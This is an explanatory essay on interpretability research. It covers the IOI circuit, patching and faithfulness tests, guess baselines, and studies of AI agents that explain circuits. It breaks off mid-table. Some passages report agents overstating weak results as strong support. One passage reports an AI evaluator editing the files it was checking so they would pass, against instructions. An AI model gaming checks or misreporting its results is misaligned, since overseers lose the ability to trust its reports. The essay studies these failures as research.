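# Can prior-driven guesses pass as mechanistic findings in interpretability research?

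## What makes a mechanistic claim more than a good guess

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. A mechanistic claim is a statement about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part computes. Most of these claims concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Transformers resemble one another, so a person who knows how they usually work can often name a plausible mechanism before running any experiments. Such a prior-driven guess rests on general knowledge of transformers or of the task, without evidence from the network in question. It may still score well on the field's usual tests, so a good score alone does not show whether researchers have learned anything about the network.

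GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured which attention heads (components that move information between words) act most strongly and directly on the choice between the two names. Five stood out, all in the last three layers. Three of them copy "Mary" to the output, and the other two make "Mary" less likely. All five attend strongly to "Mary", so looking at where they attend would not reveal this difference. Someone who has read the literature, if asked what a head in the last few layers does here, would say that it copies the right name. That guess is right for three of the five heads and wrong for two.

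### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after a given layer as a plain sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

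stream = token embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

Each token starts as a vector called its embedding. After the last layer, the network turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each part of it contributed to a logit.

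Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, reads most from those with the highest weights, and writes the result into the stream. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a high weight. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform what the stream holds at one position at a time, and they often retrieve facts. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers study features instead. A feature is a direction or other geometric structure in the space of a network's internal values. It tracks a concept and affects the behaviour connected with that concept. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task.

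### The IOI circuit

Researchers call the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification, or IOI. A sentence introduces two people and repeats one of them, and the correct completion is the other person's name. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56.

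The proposed circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Together they carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and signal that the name has occurred before.
- Previous Token Heads copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it.
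- Induction Heads use that copied information to send the same signal as the Duplicate Token Heads by another route.
- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the Name Movers away from "John".
- Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
- Negative Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.
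- Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when researchers disable the Name Movers.

Wang and colleagues had evidence beyond attention weights for their claim that Name Mover heads copy names. They computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was in more than 95% of cases for all three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

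### The usual tests

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input, to see whether the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The model processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", while the researcher stores its internal values. It then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". Finally it processes the corrupted prompt again, with one component's value restored from the clean run. If LD stands for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of the patch is

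(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

which is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it brings back the clean result in full. A high value shows that the component carries something that differs between the two prompts. What the component computes is a further question. Direction matters too, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out: restoring a clean value tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and inserting a corrupted value tests whether the clean one was necessary. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, although damaging A alone breaks the behaviour. A weak effect does not clear a component either. When Zhang and Nanda patched the IOI heads one at a time and measured logit differences, they detected only one of the three Name Movers.

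Circuit faithfulness measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head outside their circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. They left the MLP layers intact. The whole model's mean logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

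Interchange-intervention accuracy applies when researchers propose an explicit algorithm. They run the network on one input, swap in an internal value from a second input, and make the matching swap in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the score as a proportion:

swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested

In the IOI task, the algorithm might store which of the two names is repeated. Inserting that value from a sentence that repeats "Mary" into the run on a sentence that repeats "John" makes the algorithm output "John". The swap counts as a success if the corresponding swap in the network has the same result. This test is stricter than checking answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small logic network that is right on all four of its possible inputs but disagrees with the proposed algorithm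 on 6 of 32 swaps, an agreement rate of 81.25%. The 32 swaps come from testing 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the algorithm's two internal variables. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts each match as evidence for the algorithm. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) objects that the average agreement rate does not show how the failures are distributed over the inputs.

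An auto-interpretability score measures how well a feature's written label predicts its activity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a person or a language model reads the label and predicts how active the feature will be on various inputs. Researchers then compare the predictions with the recorded activity. A label such as "names of people" scores well if the feature is active on names and inactive elsewhere, regardless of how the feature affects the output.

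The last common test is agreement with a published explanation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used it to grade an AI system that explains circuits. A second language model, acting as judge, reads the system's account of a component and picks the published description that fits best. One score is the share of components that the judge matches to the correct published group. Another applies the same check to the groups the system formed and averages over them. A third doesn't use the judge. Instead, a program pairs the system's groups with the published ones to get the most matches possible, then counts the components that fall into corresponding groups. The score expected by chance varies by task. The published IOI grouping in this test has six classes, so a judge picking at random would be right one time in six, compared with half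 the time on a number-comparison task with two classes.

### How a false or untested story can pass

It may be possible to predict a model's behavior correctly without examining its internals. Wang and colleagues used their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit to predict that if GPT-2 small finds the right name by spotting the repeated one, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence that mentions "Mary", the right answer, again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, which rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. But the researchers conceded that with enough effort someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. The result supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, but is much weaker evidence about which heads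 are responsible. An AI system may even be able to identify the published heads by number, as Haklay and colleagues found when they asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit.

A network that lacks the mechanism may pass the same test. To check, researchers need to apply the same method to a null model, a network they know lacks the mechanism, such as one with random weights. If a feature label scores 0.8 on both the trained network and the random one, the score is no evidence of anything the trained network learned. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's persistent problems, and recommend comparing every circuit with random sets of components of the same size. The copying test on the Name Movers included a similar comparison, with the average head. The Name Movers' score of 95% would mean little if the average head had reached 90%.

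Several mechanisms may fit the evidence equally well, which is called non-identifiability. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit, which had a gap of 0.46. The faithfulness test therefore could not show that the smaller circuit was missing anything. The researchers added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model and checks whether the two still perform alike. When heads were removed at random, the smaller circuit failed this test and the full circuit passed. But when the researchers used a search procedure to find the removals that most widened the gap between circuit and model, the full circuit's gap reached 3.09, or 87% of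 the original logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about as badly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own. Researchers often use scores for behavioural faithfulness as evidence of explanatory faithfulness. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten well-known interpretability papers and judged that five offered a test score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed for the score to support it. Three more did this in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves and a single person coded them, so the count shows that the practice occurs in prominent work but not how common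 it is.

Finally, a result may hold only for one network or one sample. Activation patching gives evidence only about the prompts used, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. The IOI circuit comes from 15 templates and one trained network. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, a few heads again acted directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. GPT-2 small might also have developed a different circuit if it had been trained with another seed (the random number that fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its data).

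### What a guess would have scored

Researchers can measure how much of a score comes from general knowledge. They give the same questions to a person or a language model with no access to the network's internals, and grade the answers the same way. The resulting score is the guess baseline.

Here is an invented example. An AI system runs experiments on a circuit, explains its heads, and scores 0.80 for agreement with the published explanation. A second system sees only a description of the task and the layer of each head, and scores 0.70. The guess left 0.30 to gain, and the experiments earned at most 0.10 of that:

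(0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33

It is "at most" because a better-read guesser might have scored higher. With a score of 0.78, for example, only 0.02 would remain. A difference of 0.10 is also only about two heads, and slightly less, on a circuit of 18 heads, the size of the IOI circuit in Haklay and colleagues' test. Barez and colleagues propose the same subtraction for explanations meant for people. They measure how often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with the explanation, and subtract how often they do so without it.

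The subtraction is a little unfair to careful work, because the first system may have confirmed by experiment much of what the second assumed, and the score doesn't reflect that. The guesses behind the 0.70 baseline may also all be true. Researchers need priors, because there are far more possible hypotheses about a network than anyone can test. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore separate exploratory experiments, which suggest a hypothesis, from confirmatory ones, which check it. Researchers go wrong when they present the hypothesis as the conclusion, which Sharkey and colleagues call "regrettably commonplace".

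Testing can add a lot to a good guess, as the Induction Heads of the IOI circuit show. Earlier work had described such heads: after a sequence A B … A, they predict B. Wang and colleagues recognised the type by its attention pattern and confirmed it on repeated sequences of random tokens. Further tests showed that in this circuit the heads pass on where the repeated name first stood, rather than predicting the token that came next last time, as the earlier description would suggest. The researchers replaced the output of the Induction and Duplicate Token Heads with values from sentences in which the repeated name first stood in a different place. The logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. With different names in the same places, the drop was under 8%.

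## AI agents that explain published circuits

AI agents can now plan and run interpretability experiments. Haklay and colleagues built one and graded it by how well its explanations agreed with published ones. Much of their March 2026 paper discusses reasons to distrust those grades.

### The agent and its six tasks

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. It is given the components of a circuit and has to work out what each one does. It receives 20 example prompts, the layer and number of each component, and the token position where the component acts.

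The agent has four tools. One splits a prompt into numbered tokens, and another returns a head's attention weights. The third, the logit lens, turns a component's output into probabilities for the next token, as if the rest of the network contributed nothing. The fourth is activation patching. In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, writes several hypotheses and requests new experiments, some on prompts it writes itself. Once every component has a description, Claude sorts the components into groups with a shared function, without running more experiments.

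One printed trace covers head 9.9 of the IOI circuit (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), one of the three Name Movers. In the first results, the head attended to the right name with weights of 0.81 to 0.87, and the agent's first hypothesis was already that the head identifies the recipient. The agent then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names, and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting, but only for human names, and that the head carries positional information rather than the name's identity. The claim about positional information is hard to reconcile with the original IOI paper, where this head passed a copying test.

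A mistake like that may not lower the agent's score, because the judge, GPT-5, only picks the closest published description, and a wrong detail matters only if it changes the pick. The paper's three scores are component functionality accuracy (for single components), cluster functionality accuracy (for the agent's groups) and component assignment accuracy (for the grouping alone, without GPT-5). Cluster functionality accuracy is an average over groups, so a group of one head counts as much as a group of forty.

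The six tasks come from earlier papers. Two are IOI, in two different networks. The other four are comparing numbers ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should exceed 32) and predicting the last letter of an acronym, the colour of an object in a list, and the contents of a labelled box. The last column below is the score for putting every component in the biggest published group.

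| Task | Network | Components | Published groups | Share in largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

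For comparison, Haklay and colleagues also built a one-shot system. It gives Claude a fixed batch of results from the same tools, using randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and Claude writes its description in a single pass. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed, but did not consistently outperform the one-shot system. Both systems produced explanations fairly close to the published ones but did not consistently match them.

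Haklay and colleagues reply that final scores don't reflect how a system reached its answer, and that only the agent can test an idea on new prompts and revise it. That ability is an advantage for a researcher who wants to trust the answer. But either the extra experiments rarely changed the conclusions, or the three measures are too coarse to detect the changes.

The paper reports no score for a system that runs no experiments, so it lacks a baseline for guessing. The published groupings allow a rough estimate of that baseline for two tasks. In the greater-than circuit, all eight heads belong to the group that reads the starting year, and all four MLP layers belong to the group that does the comparison. Someone who knows only that heads move information and MLP layers transform it would sort all 12 components correctly.

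Guessing the heads' roles in the IOI circuit takes a little more knowledge. The agent knows where in the sentence each head acts, and only the Previous Token Heads act just after the first "John". At the second "John", the Duplicate Token Heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the Induction Heads are in layers 5 and 6. At the end of the sentence, the S-Inhibition Heads are in layers 7 and 8, before the Name Movers. A guesser who knew the order of the steps and divided the layers correctly would get 16 of the 18 heads right, missing only the two Negative Name Movers, which sit among the Name Movers and do the opposite job. Real guessers would probably divide some of the layers incorrectly, so 16 is the most this strategy can get right.

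### Memory and informed guessing

Claude may have recalled the IOI circuit rather than guessed it. Haklay and colleagues asked it, with no tools or web access, to say everything it knew about the circuit. The list they print identifies, by layer and number, all three Name Movers, all four S-Inhibition Heads, all four Induction Heads, both Previous Token Heads and all three Duplicate Token Heads. It also wrongly counts heads 1.4 and 2.2 as Duplicate Token Heads. As before, 16 of 18 heads are in the right group and the Negative Name Movers are missing.

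GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit less accurately. For example, it correctly labeled head 10.7 a Negative Name Mover but described it as lowering the logit of the repeated name. In the published account, the head lowers the logit of the *correct* name. GPT-5 filled in a function that would make sense for a head with that label.

A researcher who read only the transcripts of the agent's runs would have had little reason to suspect recall. Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the published terms, although the one-shot system once called head 9.9 a "name mover". Claude's explanations were also imperfect, even though it could recite most of the answer when asked.

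By contrast, when Claude was asked several times about the entity-tracking circuit, it said each time that it didn't recognise the circuit. It still often gave an account broadly like the published one. The prompts for this task list which object is in which box and then ask about one box. In the printed example, Claude said that early heads bind each object to its box, middle heads store the pairing, and late heads look up the queried box and copy out the object.

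Claude placed the late heads in layers 8 to 11, which would suit a 12-layer network like GPT-2 small. The prompt hadn't named the network, and in LLaMA-7B the heads that fetch the object sit in layers 14 to 29. Claude also said the network copies the object's identity onto the box label. In the published account, several groups of heads pass along the *position* of the right object, and a final group uses that position to find it. Claude's guess covers what almost any transformer would need for this task but misses the use of position, which someone had to discover.

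Memorisation and informed guessing call for different remedies. Asking for head numbers can expose a memorised circuit, because nobody can derive them from the task. Testing on an unpublished circuit rules out memorisation. Neither step prevents guessing, since a new circuit for a familiar kind of task is as easy to guess as an old one. Haklay and colleagues point out that the literature covers only a small set of well-established behaviours, which keeps the number of plausible answers low. Only a scored baseline of guesses would show how much that helps an agent guess correctly. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the available checks for memorisation as noisy and contested.

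### Shuffled evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They shuffled each tool's numbers at random, for instance by reassigning the attention weights among the words of the prompt, and gave the systems a mixture:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The noise level α ranges from 0, where the evidence is intact, to 1, where it is all noise. Both systems ran on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, three times at each of seven noise levels. Component accuracy hardly changed between α = 0 and α = 0.7, then fell substantially.

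The flat stretch could mean that Claude was relying on memory, or that it could still read the evidence. For example, if the shuffle moves the weight of 0.81 that one head put on the right name to some other word, then at α = 0.7 the right name keeps about 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.24 and the random word gets 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. The random word changes from prompt to prompt, but the right name comes second every time, so a careful reader of ten prompts could still see the pattern. At α = 0.9 the right name is down to 0.08, much closer to the background. A system with no memory of the circuit might therefore produce the same curve.

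The fall in scores above α = 0.7 is better evidence. It shows that memory alone doesn't account for the scores, as Haklay and colleagues conclude, but not that Claude needed the experiments to reach the right answer. Shuffled results are misleading as well as uninformative, and the agent's instructions tell it to base its conclusions only on experimental results. A system that had memorized the circuit but followed those instructions would also do badly when its tools returned shuffled results. The score at α = 1 therefore can't serve as a guess baseline, because a system with no results might well do better than one with false results.

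### When the published label is doubtful

Agreement with human explanations is a good measure of an agent only if those explanations are right. An earlier paper labels head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, as a previous-token head, meaning that it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, and the previous token got its highest attention weight in only 42% of cases.

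The label may still be right, because the earlier paper gave it for the IOI task and a head can play other roles in other tasks. But 42% is low for a head named for what it attends to, and an agent that honestly reported this could lose marks.

The same doubt applies on a larger scale to the entity-tracking circuit. Its largest group consists of 40 "value fetcher" heads, which supposedly attend to the right object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the right object in at least half the examples, so the label describes many of the heads poorly, even if it fits the group's combined effect. Head 24.5, for example, attended most strongly to the right object in 17% of examples, and in 66% the logit lens showed its output favouring a wrong object from the prompt.

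So Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change little. For each pair they swap the weights that decide where a head attends (KQ), and separately the weights that decide what it writes (OV). After each swap they compare the network's next-token probabilities with the original ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

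distance = ½ × (√JSD after the KQ swap + √JSD after the OV swap)

They average this over 40 examples and check whether heads in the same group are close together. A head's silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its mean distance to its own group and *b* is its mean distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean tighter groups.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21 on average, the agent's groups 0.03, the one-shot system's groups −0.08, and random groups −0.28. So both systems found some real structure, though less than the human researchers had. On the acronyms task, however, the published groups scored 0.16, while the best run of each system reached 0.30. On coloured objects, the published groups scored only 0.02, about the same as the two systems.

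This measure avoids relying on doubtful human labels, but it can't detect recall. A system that reproduced the published IOI groups from memory would score 0.21. The measure also covers only the grouping, so a system could group the heads correctly and still describe every group wrongly.

### Circuits with known roles

Researchers can also get a trustworthy answer key by building the networks themselves. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) does this with AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 small transformers with 163 components whose roles are known.

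The construction starts with a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. The Tracr compiler turns the program into a transformer, so each component's role follows from a line of code. The compiled weights look nothing like those of a trained network, so InterpBench, an earlier benchmark, trains a more natural network to match each compiled one. Training rewards the new network when swapping internal values has the same effect in both networks, and penalises it when components outside the circuit affect the output. Khan and colleagues traced each trained component back to its line of code and recorded its role. They left out InterpBench's two IOI networks because agents might remember the answer.

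In one of the networks, the output at each position is the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP layer marks every "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The MLP layer gets the tag "indicator" and the head gets "aggregator". The other three tags are "mapper" for a component that transforms one input at a time, "combiner" for one that merges several signals, and "router" for one that moves content between positions.

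The agent, called HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to three in all. Then it assigns a tag, writes a description of the component, and states what task the whole network performs. Two language models grade each description 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly right) or 1 (right), and the lower grade counts.

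| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive when compared with guessing. Of the 163 components, 72 are mappers, so answering "mapper" every time scores 44%. The agent also has access to each component's type (attention head or MLP layer). Every indicator, mapper and combiner is an MLP layer, and every aggregator and router is a head. Answering "mapper" for each MLP layer and "aggregator" for each head gets 104 right, or 64%. Someone could use either strategy without examining any of the networks, as long as they knew which tags were most common.

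Against that baseline, Qwen's 67% is almost nothing. Claude's 79% is a real gain, though it covers only about two fifths of the distance from the guess to a perfect score:

(0.79 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.42

Good descriptions are harder to fake than correct tags. Qwen's score drops from 0.67 on tags to 0.25 on descriptions, and the other three models' scores drop by 0.17 to 0.28. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, since descriptions can earn half credit, but the "x" network shows what a tag leaves out. One description was right that the head collects a running fraction from earlier positions, but wrong that it attends mainly to the positions with an "x". The head attends to all of them equally and averages the "x" marks. The description earned half credit, whereas the tag "aggregator" is correct for either attention pattern.

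The task descriptions are weaker evidence than they appear, because HyVE sees examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It is instructed to trust those examples if they conflict with the mechanism it found. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same model as HyVE, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Like HyVE, it described about 77% of the tasks correctly, but it carried out a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. It did worse than HyVE on tags and component descriptions, which depend more on looking inside the network.

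### Where the tests failed

The agents had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming sensible ones. On a sample of 17 components, one of the researchers rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observations. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each averaged 1.94 out of 2.

GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, averaging 1.71 out of 2, but almost half of its code runs ended in an error. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its test designs averaged only 1.24. One plan for the "x" network was to disable the averaging head and check whether the running fraction became less accurate. That would show that the head matters, but it wouldn't distinguish equal attention from attention to the "x" positions, which is what the description that got half marks had wrong. The human raters agreed only moderately on what makes a good test, so small differences between the models' design scores mean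 little.

Many of the coding errors were mundane, such as arrays of the wrong shape or positions off by one. They matter because when HyVE runs out of attempts without a supported hypothesis, it keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation. That guess then enters the results and can earn full marks if it happens to be right.

Khan and colleagues also measured how much the causal tests add by removing them and passing on the first hypothesis untested. Claude's tag accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.73 and its description quality from 0.58 to 0.51. GPT-5.4's description score fell by only 0.01, and Qwen's tag accuracy rose slightly. The agents therefore achieved most of each score without causal tests. They could still observe the network's activity, so this comparison doesn't show how well they would score by guessing alone. Khan and colleagues say that even a correct hypothesis needs to be tested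 before anyone accepts it as a mechanism.

They then tried HyVE on ten components associated with sums of the form A + B + C in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model. The paper describing this circuit appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the three models they used, so recall is unlikely. Some of the components were decoys. For instance, the last MLP layer has the right answer among its top five predictions on 57% of prompts, but disabling it lowers the network's accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Anyone who expects late layers to write out the answer and checks only this layer's apparent predictions will misjudge its role.

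Three people rated each model's descriptions of ten components in one circuit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eight right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 had six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best descriptions on the small networks, had one right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a suggestive signal for a cause. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a good score on the small networks may not predict a good score elsewhere.

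Claude's work on head 16.1 is the best example in these studies of a test correcting a guess. The head attends mostly to the third number, so Claude first proposed, reasonably, that it is the main carrier of that number. Disabling the head showed that this was wrong, because accuracy did not change. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup, and tested this by disabling two other heads that carry the same number. With those disabled, disabling head 16.1 as well did substantial damage. The researchers also measured a large drop in accuracy, from 41% to 12%.

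### Results with later models

Nobody appears to have rerun either set of circuits with newer models. The closest later test, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026), sets a different problem. It asked ten agents to search a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite a network's activity as a few active features out of many. The network was Gemma-2-9B-IT, and the autoencoder had 131,072 features. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, the agent had to find the feature that best represents it. This is harder to guess than a role in a circuit, because a feature's meaning can't be inferred from its number.

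The agents did well at finding features that are active on the right texts and inactive on others. Kimi K3 scored 92.9 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5 scored 91.9, compared with 98.9 for the features that experts had chosen. The agents did much worse at finding features that, when strengthened, push the network's writing towards the concept. The best agent on this test, Grok 4.6, scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. Part of that gap may exist because some of the experts' features came from public steering presets, which people had picked for this purpose. Even so, the results show the same weakness as those of the earlier models, which is that a feature can fit a concept closely and still have little effect on what the network does.

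Other agents look for mechanisms that nobody has published, so they can't simply recall the answer. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a system running on Claude Opus 4.7 to study how Pythia-1B handles a person's false belief. Disabling one attention head that the system identified cut the network's accuracy at reporting what the person believes from 86% to 34%, while its general ability to predict text barely changed. This is evidence from the network itself, and no one could have supplied the head's number from general knowledge. It is less clear what the head computes, and a label such as "belief head" is easier to guess than the head's number.

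### Checking the code as well as the story

A reviewer who reads only the final write-up will miss many of these problems. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a system that also examines and runs the code. It is built on Claude Code, but the paper does not give the model version. The system checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether a fresh session can reproduce them without seeing the report, and whether they hold for a new input or another network.

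Bai and colleagues applied MechEvalAgent to 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents had replicated known results in ten of them and worked on open questions, such as how a network represents sarcasm, in another ten. People had written the remaining ten. Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those, plus 51 that the reviewers had missed.

One replication concerned the IOI circuit. The research agent selected a circuit and reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the published hypothesis. In the agent's own test, its circuit retained −4.2% of the network's performance, compared with 87% for the original circuit. The negative figure means that the agent's circuit, on average, slightly preferred the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. Either way, the conclusion didn't come from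 the experiment, and someone who knew the literature and read only the summary would have found nothing odd in it.

In another case, the agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions, although disabling it did only 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random components. The agent had this comparison in its results and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Goodfire, the interpretability company whose software Bai and colleagues used for their research agent, has seen the same tendency in its own work. Its *You and Your Research Agent* calls agents "biased toward optimism" and gives the example of one that described a poor classification score as a "meaningful signal". This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits these cases.

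The figure of 51 needs some caution because MechEvalAgent ran three times on each project and recorded a failure if any run found one, while a single human reviewer, always one of the paper's authors, went through each project once. Some disagreements also have little to do with whether a claim is true. The reviewers and the system agreed least often, in only 30–40% of cases, on whether code was needlessly repetitive. But the reviewers rated the system's judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, and its agreement with them fell from over 80% to about 45% when it couldn't run the code or could see only the report.

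The evaluator also needed supervision. In early runs it sometimes edited the files it was checking to make them pass, despite instructions not to, and the researchers had to restrict its access. It also missed 20 failures that people caught. In a study of how a network handles instructions in several languages, the research agent reported a neuron's average contribution across the whole task as +0.13, but a human reviewer noticed that the number came from a single translation exercise.

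## Activation-reading tools against reading the text alone

Researchers have also measured guess baselines for tools that turn a network's activations into English sentences. An activation here is the residual stream vector at one token and one layer. In a text-only baseline, a language model gets the question and the text the network processed, but no activations.

### How the tools work

These tools use two models. The target is the model under study, and the verbalizer takes in the target's activations and writes about them. The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target.

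Patchscopes (2024) needs no training when the target and the verbalizer are copies of the same model. Researchers run the target on a text, take the activation at the last token, and insert it into the verbalizer as it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". They treat the verbalizer's completion as a description of the activation.

Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer first, on questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone the assistant takes. It inserts the activations of all the tokens at one layer.

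Activation oracles extend LIT with more varied training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples. Some ask yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. Others ask for up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the ones whose activations the oracle received. Each activation *v* goes in at a placeholder token, where the oracle's own vector is *h*:

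new *h* = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

The bars stand for length, so whatever goes in has the same length as *h*.

Natural-language autoencoders work without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

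1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activations / variance of the activations)

The reconstruction score is 0 if the second model always outputs the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The trained autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. The objective doesn't require the description to be true. Training also starts from guesses. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises texts without seeing any activations, and the verbalizer learns to imitate those summaries. That step alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, about half the final score.

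### Where a right answer can come from

Suppose the target model processes the text "United States", and the verbalizer, when asked about the currency, outputs "dollar". The target may have retrieved "dollar" and stored it in the activation, or the activation may encode only the country's name and the verbalizer, also a language model, may have supplied the currency itself.

In text inversion, a tool recovers the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) points out that oracles are especially prone to this because about 600,000 of their training examples involve predicting nearby words. Anthropic's post on activation oracles describes a subtler problem. A target model's activations may encode several clues that a user is Irish without encoding that the user is Irish. An oracle might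 infer this from the clues, and the researcher would then wrongly attribute the inference to the target model.

### Same questions, no activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reuses questions from earlier papers' evaluations of Patchscopes and LIT. The questions cover six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and the constellation a star belongs to. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B each described its own activations. For the text-only baseline, the same model received the original text and the question, with no extra training.

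| Average accuracy | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
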